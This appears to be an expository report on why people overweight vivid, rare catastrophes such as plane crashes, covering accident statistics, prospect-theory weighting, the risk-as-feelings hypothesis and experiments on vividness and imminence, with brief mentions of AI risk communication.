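# Vividness, Immediacy and the Overweighting of Rare Catastrophes: From Fear of Flying to AI Risk Communication

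## The fear-of-flying pattern and the terms used to describe it

Risk researchers distinguish between how likely people think a harm is and how strongly they react to it. The two often don't match, and fear of flying is a familiar example. A traveller planning a 500-mile journey knows that flying is safer than driving, but she is afraid of flying and has little fear of driving, so she takes the car.

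*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes this pattern in people who have no phobia. Many feel powerful fear about outcomes "that they recognize as highly unlikely", such as plane crashes, and little fear about more likely hazards, such as car accidents. This mismatch is a common source of inner conflict, and people go to some trouble to "conquer their fears". According to the paper, it occurs because fear responds to things other than probability. The same issue arises with other rare disasters and, more recently, with the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI). This report starts with aviation because the data are so good.

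### Flying and driving in the same unit

The risks of flying and driving are usually compared per passenger-mile, which the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Pocket Guide to Transportation* defines as one passenger transported one mile. A vehicle carrying five passengers for three miles therefore produces fifteen passenger-miles. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* uses US Department of Transportation data to give 2023 death rates of 0.003 per 100 million passenger-miles by air and 0.53 by car and truck. The road rate is nearly 180 times the air rate.

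Even that ratio understates the safety of airliners. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics attributes all 20 air deaths to on-demand air taxis, which are small planes, and none to the large airlines or commuter carriers. But one year without an airline death proves little. In 2025, the crash of PSA Airlines flight 5342 killed 64 people. The National Academies' *Critical Issues in Transportation for 2024 and Beyond* (2024) cites a more informative ten-year comparison, in which the death rate per passenger-mile in cars and other light vehicles was 595 times the rate on scheduled airlines.

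Readers may know a higher death rate for the roads. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle-miles, and the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99. These numbers include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and the agency divides by vehicle-miles, however many people are in each vehicle. Its rate for 2023 was 1.26, compared with the 0.53 above. Both figures are correct, but only the lower one is comparable with a passenger-mile rate for aircraft. The UK Department for Transport similarly cautions in *Modal comparisons* that coverage and the definitions of injuries and accidents differ between modes of travel.

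Miles are also an awkward unit for flying, since much of the danger lies in take-off and landing, and a long flight has only one of each. Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at MIT, prefers deaths per boarding, which measures the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found one death per 13.7 million boardings worldwide in 2018–2022. In the two groups of countries with the better records, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil, the figure was about one per 80 million. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, gives 78 deaths per billion passengers for 2025, or one in about 12.8 million, which is close to Barnett's worldwide figure.

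At 0.53 deaths per 100 million miles, driving 500 miles carries a risk of death of about 1 in 380,000. Flying instead carries a risk of about 1 in 80 million, at the rate for the safer countries, so the drive is about 200 times as dangerous. It is roughly as dangerous as boarding an airliner was in 1968–1977, when there was one death per 350,000 boardings. A sober driver in a new car runs less risk than the average driver, so the gap for any one person may be smaller, but the risk of driving would have to fall by a factor of about 200 to match that of flying.

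### Two errors that look alike

Suppose the traveller believed that one flight in ten thousand crashes. Her fear would then be reasonable given her belief, but the belief would be wrong. People often form such beliefs through the *availability heuristic*, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Plane crashes make international news, while most fatal car accidents get a paragraph in a local paper. Learning the *base rate*, the measured frequency of an event, such as fatal crashes per million flights, should calm someone who has only overestimated the danger.

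The traveller described at the start knows the base rate and drives anyway, so telling her the number again will not help. Her error, if it is one, lies in how she uses it. The *decision weight* of an outcome is the influence that its probability has on a choice, which can differ from the probability itself. *Overweighting* means giving an outcome more influence on a choice than its probability warrants.

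An investigator cannot tell from her choice to drive or her reported worry alone whether she overestimates the chance of a plane crash or overweights it. The investigator has to get her probability estimate separately and then check whether her behaviour fits it. The same person can also do both, overestimating the chance and then giving even that inflated estimate too much weight.

*Probability neglect* is an extreme form of overweighting in which a person reacts to the possibility of an outcome with little regard for how likely it is. A traveller in this state would feel much the same about a flight whether the chance of dying were one in a million or one in 80 million.

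### How much weight a small probability receives

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) introduced decision weights in *Prospect Theory*. These weights replace probabilities and are too high for unlikely outcomes and generally too low for the rest. They suggested that this might help explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec connects this to accidents, since overweighting the small probability of a loss makes people more averse to it.

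Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured the weights in three one-hour sessions with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble with its probabilities stated, for example a 25% chance to win $150 and a 75% chance to win $50, next to seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each sure amount, then did so again with a more finely spaced list. The point at which the student switched showed how much the gamble was worth to them. When the chance of a loss was 10% or less, the students made the cautious choice about 80% of the time. Overestimation can hardly explain this result, because the probabilities were on the screen and nobody had to estimate them.

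The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to these choices was

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is its decision weight, and g sets how far the weights bend away from the probabilities. If g equals 1, the weight equals the probability. The median value of g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

Take a 1% chance of a loss, so that p = 0.01 and g = 0.69:

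- 0.01^0.69 is about 0.0417, which is the top of the fraction.
- 0.99^0.69 is about 0.9931, and adding 0.0417 gives 1.0348.
- Raising 1.0348 to the power 1/0.69 gives about 1.051.
- Dividing 0.0417 by 1.051 gives about 0.040.

A 1% chance of loss therefore receives a weight of about 4%. By the same formula, a 10% chance receives about 17%, while a 50% chance receives about 45% and a 90% chance about 77%.

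The 4% is a rough figure. Tversky and Kahneman describe their curve as a reasonably good approximation between 5% and 95%, and 1% falls outside that range. In their raw data, students overweighted a 1% chance of loss, but by how much depended on the stakes. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a sure loss of $14. The average losses on those gambles are $2 and $4. The fitted curve, combined with their estimate of how people value losses of different sizes, implies sure losses of about $5 and $10.

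Plane crashes are far less likely than anything in that experiment. One could put 1 in 80 million into the formula and get a weight of about 1 in 280,000, but no data stand behind that answer. Tversky and Kahneman themselves say that the function misbehaves near its ends, where people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether. (Ignoring a small probability is close to the opposite of probability neglect as defined above, despite the similar wording. A person who ignores the chance of a crash feels safe, and a person who neglects how small it is feels afraid.)

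More fundamentally, the curve alone cannot explain why the traveller drives, because it always gives a larger probability a larger weight. Driving is more likely to kill her than flying, so if death is equally bad either way, the curve gives the drive more weight and implies that she should fly. With g at 0.69, the 200-fold gap between the two risks shrinks to about 40-fold, but it does not reverse. To explain her choice, the weight has to depend on which death she is thinking about as well as on how likely it is. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, similarly criticise models of this kind for giving a 1% probability the same weight whether a dollar or the person's life is at stake.

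### Feelings now and feelings later

The curve may leave out the fear itself. Rick and Loewenstein separate two ways emotion can enter a decision, following earlier work by Loewenstein with Elke Weber and others and with Jennifer Lerner. In their example, an investor deciding whether to buy a stock can imagine how disappointed she would be if she bought it and the price fell. That disappointment is an *expected emotion*, a feeling that a person predicts having once the outcome is known. She may also feel afraid as she thinks about the price falling, and this fear is an *immediate emotion*, which she experiences while deciding.

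*Risk as Feelings* calls expected emotions "anticipated" and the immediate fear or dread that a risk arouses "anticipatory". The terms are easy to mix up, and "expected" and "immediate" are clearer.

The difference matters for the traveller because standard theories of choice can account for expected emotions fairly easily. She predicts how she would feel in a failing aircraft, multiplies that by a probability of 1 in 80 million, and gets almost nothing. But she feels immediate fear while booking the ticket, and she feels it in full even on flights that land safely.

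Two properties of a risk come up repeatedly as possible causes of such fear. *Vividness* is how easily and concretely a person can picture the outcome. *Immediacy* is how near in time the harm is or feels, and it can change while the probability stays the same. For example, a flight is no more dangerous an hour before departure than it was six months earlier.

### Why flying is a clean case

Airlines made 38 million flights in 2025, and safety agencies investigate and count the fatal accidents, so one can measure an overreaction to flying. If the traveller drives purely to lower her chance of dying, she is acting as though the flight carried a risk above 1 in 380,000, more than 200 times the real risk.

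The base rate varies from year to year, but by far less than a factor of 200. ICAO counted 10 fatal accidents in 2024 and 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people. Between the same two years, the measure of fatality risk used by IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights, compared with a five-year average of 0.12.

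She might know the base rate and still reasonably choose to drive, because several hours of dread are unpleasant and she may accept some added risk to avoid them. For this journey, driving adds a little under 3 in a million to her risk of death. She may or may not think avoiding the dread is worth that risk, but she cannot reasonably consider driving the safer option.

AI is a harder case because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a base rate, though some lesser AI harms happen often enough to count. The public and officials may react to AI harms as the traveller reacts to the flight, responding more strongly to what is vivid and near than to what is likely. Testing this with surveys requires distinguishing *psychological closeness*, how near and relevant to oneself a risk feels, from *salience*, how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important.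 A person can score high on either without having any particular probability in mind.

A vivid message may get people to attend to a danger they have ignored, but it may also cause *distortion*, a change in someone's probability estimate that the information they were given does not justify. With flying, anyone can check for distortion by comparing the new estimate with the accident record.

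## The theory that feelings about a risk can depart from its probability

The traveller who drives because she is afraid to fly may still judge the flight to be safe. Most theories of choice explain her decision by that judgement alone. In 2001, George Loewenstein, a researcher in economics and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, and three colleagues proposed the *risk-as-feelings hypothesis*, in which fear affects her decision separately from her judgement.

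Loewenstein and colleagues set out the theory in a review paper. They gathered results from clinical psychology, neuroscience and decision research and built a hypothesis to fit them. They added little data of their own, mainly a questionnaire that 115 students answered. The case for the theory therefore rests on many separate studies, which other researchers often ran for other purposes.

### How the model works

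In the older view, which Loewenstein and colleagues call *consequentialist*, a person considers what could happen under each option, judges how likely and how good or bad each outcome is, and combines these judgements to choose. The emotions a person expects to feel can count among the outcomes. Any immediate emotions, felt while deciding, do not affect the choice.

The risk-as-feelings model keeps this process and adds to it:

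1. The person evaluates the risk, based largely on the probabilities and the outcomes.
2. The evaluation arouses feelings. Someone who concludes that a lump may be cancer becomes frightened.
3. Feelings change the evaluation in turn. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had just read a sad newspaper article gave higher risk estimates for causes of death such as floods and disease than people who had read a happy one.
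4. Feelings also have causes of their own, such as vividness and immediacy, which hardly affect the evaluation.
5. The evaluation and the feelings together produce behaviour. When they conflict, the feelings often win.

Loewenstein and colleagues replace the term "decision" in older models with "behaviour", because a driver who slams on the brakes when the car skids on ice has not made a decision in the usual sense.

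Most psychologists agree that evaluations and feelings affect each other, but the claim that feelings can arise without any evaluation is more controversial. A sudden noise frightens people before they know what made it, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux traced a possible route for such reactions. Signals can pass from the thalamus, which does crude processing of sensory information, to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, without going through the cortex. People injected with the drug procaine report panic that disturbs them because they can see no reason for it.

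The model also holds that evaluations affect behaviour partly through feelings, but the evidence for this is less direct. In one study, anxious people made more cautious choices than others when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for a hypothetical other person. This is what one would expect if their caution came from their own fear rather than from a more pessimistic view of the odds.

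Loewenstein and colleagues designed a questionnaire that asked students to imagine being in a taxi with a drunk driver, with a five-mile walk as the only alternative. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.71 and the average student's at 3.16. They also rated themselves more likely to get out, at 2.93 against 2.39. Students who saw a larger gap between themselves and the average student in worry tended to see a larger gap in behaviour too (a correlation of 0.58). These results fit the theory, but they would also fit if students like to think of themselves as more sensible than their peers.

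### What feelings respond to

On this account, fear is largely a reaction to mental images, so vividness matters. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross illustrated this with two descriptions of the same death. The first reads, "Jack sustained fatal injuries in an auto accident." In the second, a truck rolls over onto Jack's car and crushes his skull. The outcome is the same, so a consequentialist should react equally to both, but the second description arouses more emotion. People who report more vivid mental images also salivate more when they think about their favourite food, and the same warning may frighten them more.

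Immediacy differs from vividness because it can change while the mental image stays the same. Fear tends to rise as a threat approaches, even if the person's estimates of its probability and severity don't change. Loewenstein and colleagues think this is adaptive, because an animal that feared distant dangers as much as present ones would be unlikely to survive long in a hostile environment. As a side effect, people agree to a risk in advance and back out at the last moment. The traveller might calmly book a flight in January and then cancel it on the morning of departure. However, according to Rick and Loewenstein, people often want to get an unpleasant event over with because they dread it while they wait, so a distant threat can arouse weaker fear at any one moment but more fear in total.

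Loewenstein and colleagues also use mental images to explain why probability has little effect on feelings. A person's image of winning the lottery is about the same whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. Likewise, an image of a crash doesn't include its probability. Fear should therefore jump when the chance of a harm goes from zero to 1%, and then change little as the chance rises further. They claim that fear responds to probability much less than the evaluation of the risk does, not that it doesn't respond at all.

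This theory could explain both the overweighting that Kahneman and Tversky described and why a single curve cannot account for the traveller's choice. If fear and hope cause the overweighting, the curve should be flatter for outcomes that arouse strong emotion, so a plane crash could get more weight than a much more likely car crash.

The last cause is evolution. Rats raised in cages show fear at the smell of cat fur even though they have never met a cat. Monkeys raised in cages do not fear snakes at first, but they learn to almost immediately after watching another monkey react fearfully to one. When researchers showed them a tape of a monkey that seemed afraid of a flower, they did not learn to fear flowers. Loewenstein and colleagues infer that humans, too, readily learn to fear snakes, spiders, heights and enclosed spaces, but are slow to fear guns, cars, cigarettes and hamburgers.

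An airliner is an enclosed space at a great height, so fear of flying fits this list well. But the list can't explain why many people fear nuclear waste and pesticides, which our ancestors never encountered. Evolution is the hardest of the four causes to test on a new technology, because one can usually find some ancient danger that the technology resembles.

### Fear from other sources, and fear that takes over

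Loewenstein and Lerner (2003), in *The Role of Affect in Decision Making*, extended this thinking from risk to decisions in general, including choices between costs and benefits that occur at different times. Their handbook chapter is also a review, organised around a framework that Pfister and Böhm (2008), in *The multiplicity of emotions*, describe as a timeline from deliberation through the choice to its outcome. Immediate emotions occur during deliberation, and expected emotions are about the outcome.

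The chapter also divides immediate emotions by their source. *Integral* emotions come from thinking about the decision, such as fear of a crash while booking a flight. *Incidental* emotions come from elsewhere, such as a quarrel that morning or an anxious temperament, but can still affect the decision.

Rick and Loewenstein's later chapter applies the same scheme to economics. Economists can fit integral emotions into standard theory, with some strain, by supposing that people learn about their own tastes from their feelings. Incidental emotions pose a real challenge to the theory because they are, by definition, unrelated to the decision. Rick and Loewenstein cite evidence that a country's stock market drops after its football team is eliminated from the World Cup. If moods can affect investors this way, some of the fear that a person reports about one risk may be about something else.

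Loewenstein and Lerner also argued that as immediate emotions grow stronger, they gradually take control of the decision and override rational thinking, a claim that Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) quote and build on in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*. Mild unease about flying would be one consideration among several, but terror would determine the decision by itself. In an example from Rick and Loewenstein, sexually aroused men were less likely than others to say that they would use a condom, though they were just as aware that withdrawal can fail to prevent pregnancy.

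The claim is plausible but hard to test with intense fear. Loewenstein and colleagues note that most experiments on emotion and decisions induce rather mild feelings, because terrifying volunteers is problematic. Much of what researchers know about intense fear comes from patients with anxiety disorders, who may not be typical.

### How other accounts differ

Sunstein (2002) points out in *Probability Neglect* that the availability heuristic can explain a good deal without appealing to emotion. Sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake, then fall steadily as memories fade. People who have seen no recent disaster can also feel too safe, and Sunstein suspects this is one reason airport security was lax before the attacks of September 2001. Availability therefore predicts errors in both directions, as does the risk-as-feelings hypothesis.

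The two accounts differ over the role of a person's probability estimate. If availability fully explains the response, a memorable flood makes people buy insurance because they now think another flood is more likely. But Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found in 1978 that experience of a disaster made people more likely to insure even after allowing for how likely they thought a future one was. Worry could well explain the remaining effect, though people who have been through a flood may also have learned how much damage it does.

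The psychologist Paul Slovic and several colleagues proposed the *affect heuristic*, the idea that people judge how risky or beneficial something is by consulting their general good or bad feeling about it. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, from Slovic's group, links the heuristic to a fast, intuitive mode of thinking that is based on feeling and works alongside slower analysis. The best evidence for the heuristic is that whatever people dislike seems to them both riskier and less useful. Yet in the real world risk and benefit tend to go together, since people tolerate dangerous activities only if they get something out of them.

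The affect heuristic treats feeling as an input to the estimate of risk, so the two should usually agree, and someone who hates flying should also think it dangerous. The traveller hates flying but thinks it safe. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the affect heuristic does not rule out this combination, but it gives no particular reason to expect it.

Slovic's earlier work with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked which qualities of a hazard make it seem risky. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission funded much of this, because it wanted to know why the public's view of nuclear power was so far from its engineers' estimates. The qualities boil down to two factors:

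- *Dread* covers a perceived lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and the feeling of dread itself.
- *Unknown risk* covers hazards that seem new, unobservable, poorly understood or slow to do harm.

David Holtgrave and Elke Weber later found that a model based on probabilities and outcomes predicted people's ratings of health and financial risks better when they added the dread qualities. People therefore seem to respond emotionally even to investments. However, using dread to explain fear is partly circular, because the dread qualities include the feeling of dread itself.

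The unknown-risk factor is also hard to reconcile with immediacy. If slow harms seem more sinister, delay should add to concern, but Loewenstein and colleagues expect distance in time to dull fear. Both can be true of radiation, because the exposure may happen today and the cancer decades later. The two predictions conflict when the exposure itself lies in the future.

Sunstein argues that strong emotions fix people's attention on the worst outcome and lead them to neglect its probability. He calls this probability neglect. He adds that large differences in probability often still matter to people, but less than standard theory predicts once emotions are engaged. Sunstein and Zeckhauser use the theory mainly to explain overreaction. They expect individuals, companies and governments to take too many precautions against unlikely but dreadful outcomes, especially where someone can take credit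 for acting.

The theory also applies to outrage, which can lead people to disregard probability much as fear can. People respond with outrage to radiation from nuclear waste, which others have imposed on them, but hardly at all to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into their basements. The lack of outrage helps explain why radon worries so few people even though it is invisible and slow to harm, two traits that make up part of the unknown-risk factor.

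The accounts differ in what they imply for a frightened flyer who learns the true accident rate and believes it.

| Account | What it implies for the flyer | When it implies too little concern |
|---|---|---|
| Availability heuristic | Her fear falls along with her estimate | No examples come to mind |
| Affect heuristic | Her estimate drifts back up unless she comes to dislike flying less | People like the activity |
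| Probability neglect | Her fear hardly changes, as long as it is strong | The outcome arouses no strong emotion |
| Risk as feelings | Her estimate falls, but her fear may not | The harm is hard to picture, distant or unlike anything humans evolved to fear |

People may have more than one motive for refusing to fly. *Probability Neglect* also describes people who accept that the risk is extremely small but still won't fly, partly because they don't want to feel the anxiety. They predict this anxiety in advance but would feel it during the flight, before they know the outcome, so it isn't quite an immediate emotion or an expected one.

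### Too little fear as well as too much

Loewenstein and colleagues argue that dangers that are not vivid, near or of a kind people evolved to fear produce too little fear, however likely they are. People recognise the threat from smoking, guns or cars but feel little fear. Policymakers may be convinced that global warming or radon calls for costly action, but the sacrifices involved "may require a level of public fear that does not exist." Conversely, public alarm about things experts consider trivial, such as traces of the pesticide Alar on apples, can force officials to act.

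Nuclear waste shows both errors with the same material. Plans to bury it at Yucca Mountain in Nevada aroused powerful emotions. Loewenstein and colleagues observe that many people were at the same time "amazingly unconcerned" that the waste was sitting at reactors close to large cities. (Most opponents did not live next to a reactor, so some of the difference may be ordinary self-interest.)

Loewenstein made a similar point about money ten years later. In *How your emotions can cost you money*, Futrelle (2011) asked him whether people should just take a deep breath before a big decision. Loewenstein replied that too much emotion is often not the problem, and that people can also be too unemotional now about something that will matter later.

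Better information could correct the neglect that availability produces, just as it could correct an overestimate. But according to the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, a person can believe that a harm is likely and serious and still not feel enough to act.

Weak sensitivity to probability is another cause of too little fear. Suppose someone is almost as afraid of a 1% chance of disaster as of a 50% chance. If the fear is excessive at 1%, it may well be inadequate at 50%. Sunstein and Zeckhauser stress only the overreaction because they are interested in very small risks. This insensitivity matters most when experts disagree about a danger's probability, since people would be about equally afraid whichever expert was right.

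The prediction is imprecise because the causes of fear can conflict. A catastrophe that people have watched in a dozen films but expect decades from now is both vivid and distant, and the theory doesn't specify which should count for more. Researchers can then explain almost any reaction afterwards by choosing the cause that fits it. A fair test has to measure vividness and nearness separately from the reaction, and also collect people's probability estimates. Loewenstein and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that researchers routinely record emotional reactions alongside probabilities and outcomes, ideally with physiological measures as well as questionnaires.

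### Why good decisions need emotion

None of these authors thinks people would decide better without feelings. The best-known evidence comes from a card game that Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues gave to patients with prefrontal cortex damage and to people without brain damage. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who stuck with them would lose money overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer.

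Both groups avoided the expensive decks right after a big loss, but the patients went back to them sooner and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win. The researchers also measured how well the players' skin conducted electricity, which rises with emotional arousal. After some experience of the game, the healthy players showed a reaction just before they drew from a risky deck, but the patients did not. Damasio concluded that such reactions, which he calls *somatic markers*, sum up an option's likely consequences in a form that people can feel. Knowing that a deck was dangerous apparently did not keep the patients away from it.

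Rick and Loewenstein single out Tiago Maia and James McClelland's critique of the experiment as particularly compelling. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that brain damage may affect more than emotion, so the missing fear might not have caused the bad choices. They also note that the result depends on the payoffs the researchers assigned to the decks. If the risky decks had paid better in the long run, the fearless patients would have come out ahead. Similarly, employees who kept their retirement savings in safe bonds out of fear missed the much higher returns on shares.

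Pfister and Böhm think that the whole debate, including the work of Loewenstein and Lerner, misleadingly treats emotion as an outside force acting on an otherwise unemotional process. In their view, emotions work within a decision, where they provide information about what is pleasant or painful, speed up urgent choices, direct attention to what is relevant and help people stick to commitments. Fear mainly speeds up choices, which is more useful when a car is coming than when someone has a week to choose between flying and driving.

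They also suggest judging emotions by whether people fear what there is reason to fear. Volz and Hertwig (2016) similarly hold that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that their rationality depends on how well they fit the environment. By this standard, the traveller is too afraid of the plane and not afraid enough of the car.

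## Experiments on vividness, nearness and probability

If fear responds more to mental images than to odds, people should pay almost as much to avoid a small chance of something frightening as to avoid a large one. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* by asking people the most they would pay to avoid either a brief, painful electric shock or, for comparison, the loss of $20. They varied the chance that it would happen. The choices were hypothetical.

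| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance | Price at 1% as a share of price at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 6% |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 70% |

Dividing the price for a 1% chance by the price for a 99% chance roughly cancels out how much people dislike the outcome and leaves the effect of its probability. Someone who paid strictly in proportion to probability would get 1 divided by 99, or about 1%. The curve Tversky and Kahneman fitted to gambles for money gives about 4%, so the 6% for losing $20 is fairly ordinary overweighting, but the 70% for the shock is far higher.

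People offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a near-certain one, and these prices are hard to reconcile. If $10 is right for the near-certain shock, avoiding the 1% chance is worth only about 10 cents. If $7 is right for the 1% chance, they should have offered nearly $700 to avoid the near-certain shock. The same insensitivity to probability can therefore look like too much concern at 1% or too little at 99%. It also appeared with pleasant outcomes, where students' valuations followed the odds less closely for a $500 coupon towards a dream trip to Paris and Rome than for a $500 discount on tuition.

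Prices are only an indirect sign of fear, but Loewenstein and colleagues also cite older experiments that measured people's heart rate and skin conductance as they waited through a countdown for a real shock. Participants knew how likely the shock was. Those who expected a stronger shock were more aroused, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero.

Weber and Hsee (1998) looked at prices and worry together. Participants said how much they would pay for various risky investments and how worried they would be while waiting for the result. Their prices varied significantly with the probabilities, but their worry did not. (A non-significant result doesn't mean that worry ignored the probabilities altogether.)

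The jump at zero also appears in what people will pay for safety. Viscusi and Magat (1987) asked about an insect spray that could poison its users. People would pay considerably more to cut the risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, even though the second cut prevents twice as many poisonings. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute this to worry, but people also prize certainty in gambles for modest sums, where they have little to fear.

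### Whether emotion explains the shock prices

McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on emotion. A 1% chance of losing $20 is easy to price because one can multiply the probability by the amount, at least roughly. A shock has no dollar amount to multiply. They report that people are typically less sensitive to probability for non-monetary outcomes, except at impossibility and certainty. As a result, people can value a small chance of getting something worth $20 more than the same chance of getting $20 in cash, and a large chance less.

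The two explanations make different predictions about objects that arouse no emotion, such as a stapler. If Rottenstreich and Hsee are right, the price people put on a chance of a stapler should follow the odds about as closely as the price they put on a chance of money. If McGraw and colleagues are right, it should follow the odds less closely, because a stapler, unlike money, isn't a numerical amount.

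An experiment published in 2007 also casts doubt on the emotional reading. Participants chose between gambles whose outcomes were real electric shocks, and the researchers fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to the choices. The resulting curve was similar to those for losing money. If dread of a shock were enough to flatten the curve, it should have done so here. However, these participants compared shocks with shocks and never had to convert one into dollars, which McGraw and colleagues think people find hard.

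Their account does little to explain why the frightened flyer treats planes differently from cars. Death in a car is as hard to turn into a number as death in a plane, so she should be equally insensitive to the probability of both. Something else must make the plane seem worse to her, and fear is still the obvious candidate.

In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was preferred by 70% of those who imagined having only a 1% chance of getting what they chose, compared with 35% of those who imagined getting it for certain. This fits the theory that an exciting prize, unlike $50, keeps most of its appeal when the chance of getting it is small, but the replication evidence is discouraging.

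Many Labs 2, a large replication project, repeated the experiment with 7,218 people. The kiss was chosen by 47% when the chance was 1% and by 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this 2018 attempt as the only one and marks it as failed. The kiss experiment concerns hope rather than fear, so its failure to replicate doesn't directly contradict the shock prices. But those prices come from the same paper, and the atlas lists no attempt to replicate them.

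A related finding about the affect heuristic, that people who judge a technology riskier also judge it less useful, has held up better. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) describes two well-powered replications of it. The relationship was strong for all three technologies in the study, although stressing that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. This is decent evidence that liking and disliking influence people's judgements of risk, but we can learn little from it about whether fear is insensitive to probability.

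### Vivid risks and vivid messages

In the best-known experiment on vividness, Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people what they would pay for life insurance on a flight (*Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, 1993). One group priced a policy that covered death from terrorism, and another priced a policy that covered death from any cause. On average, people would pay about $14 for the terrorism policy and $12 for the other, even though the second policy also covered terrorism.

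Loewenstein and colleagues attribute the difference to vividness, since "terrorism" brings a frightening picture to mind and "any cause" does not. However, people may have paid more because the mention of terrorism made it seem more likely, not because it frightened them more, so the availability heuristic would explain the result equally well. Each group also saw only one policy, so nobody knowingly paid more for less cover.

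Shiv and Huber (2000) came closer to isolating the effect of mental imagery. They asked people to choose between two products, one with a dull drawback, such as a higher price, and the other with a worrying one, such as a computer's lack of power protection. People gave the worrying drawback more weight when they were asked to think about their feelings, but not when they were also told to avoid picturing the product. The effect of feelings therefore seems to depend on imagery, at least for minor worries.

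The evidence on vivid warnings, as distinct from vivid risks, is mixed. Hendrickx, Vlek and Oppewal (1989) found that warnings about people and incidents worked better than warnings based on statistics. But Taylor and Thompson (1982) had earlier reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, observed that vividness often leaves attitudes unchanged and can move them in either direction.

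Two later experiments by Taylor and Thompson, with Rebecca Collins and Joanne Wood, may explain why people still believe that vividness persuades. People rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages did not change their attitudes more than other messages did. Frey and Eagly (1993) found that people agreed less with a concrete recorded editorial than with an abstract one. They suggested that the colourful details distracted listeners from the argument.

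Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, tried to settle the matter with a meta-analysis that combined the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants in total. Each experiment compared a vivid message with a plainer one, for example a photograph with a scientific diagram or a personal story with statistics.

On average, vividness moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions to act by 0.39. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. With a difference of 0.31, the average person who saw the vivid message was more favourable than about 62% of those who saw the plain one. That is more than Taylor and Thompson's verdict would suggest, but there are several reasons to doubt that the true effect is so large:

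- Leaving out studies with extreme results reduced the averages to 0.17 and 0.22.
- Small studies with large effects were overrepresented, which can happen when journals reject small studies that find nothing. A statistical test for this bias narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions). Blondé and Girandola concluded that bias was unlikely, but the test hardly rules it out.
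- Four-fifths of the samples were students.

Vividness changed attitudes less when the topic was negative, such as disease, than when it was positive, such as a product for sale. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect of vividness. The effect on intentions did not clearly differ between negative and positive topics. Vividness therefore seems to change attitudes more in advertising than in public warnings.

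People may avoid a message that frightens them. Leventhal and Watts (1966) showed visitors to a state fair one of three films about smoking and lung cancer that differed in how frightening they were. Those who saw the most frightening film were less willing to get a chest X-ray, but they cut down on smoking more than the others. Measuring only one of those actions would have made fear seem either effective or counterproductive.

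Vivid risks may still arouse more fear despite these weak results. Most of the experiments measured whether people agreed with a message, and a person can be frightened by a message and still reject its advice. The results do show that a vivid warning will not necessarily persuade people.

### How fear changes as a threat approaches

The laboratory evidence on nearness comes largely from experiments in which people wait for electric shocks. Breznitz (1971) told participants that they would receive a strong shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. Average heart rate was lower in the 12-minute group than in the other two, which did not differ from each other. Monat (1976) used waits of 1, 3 and 12 minutes and found that people's heart rate, skin response and reported anxiety were higher when the wait was shorter. The threatened shock was the same whatever the wait, so differences in the threat can't explain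 these results.

A delay of minutes is much shorter than the months between booking a flight and boarding it. Ned Welch (1999), one of Loewenstein's co-authors, tested a delay of a week. He offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week, and let everyone change their minds when the time came. Of the 9 who had agreed, 6 backed out, and none of the 49 who had refused decided to tell a joke.

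With only nine volunteers, the true rate of backing out could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. The direction of the switching is harder to dismiss, because many more students could have switched from no to yes and none did.

People may also back out for reasons other than fear. Liberman and Trope (1998) found that practical considerations matter more as an event gets closer. Someone who agreed to speak at a conference because the subject was interesting may later realize that she has no time to prepare.

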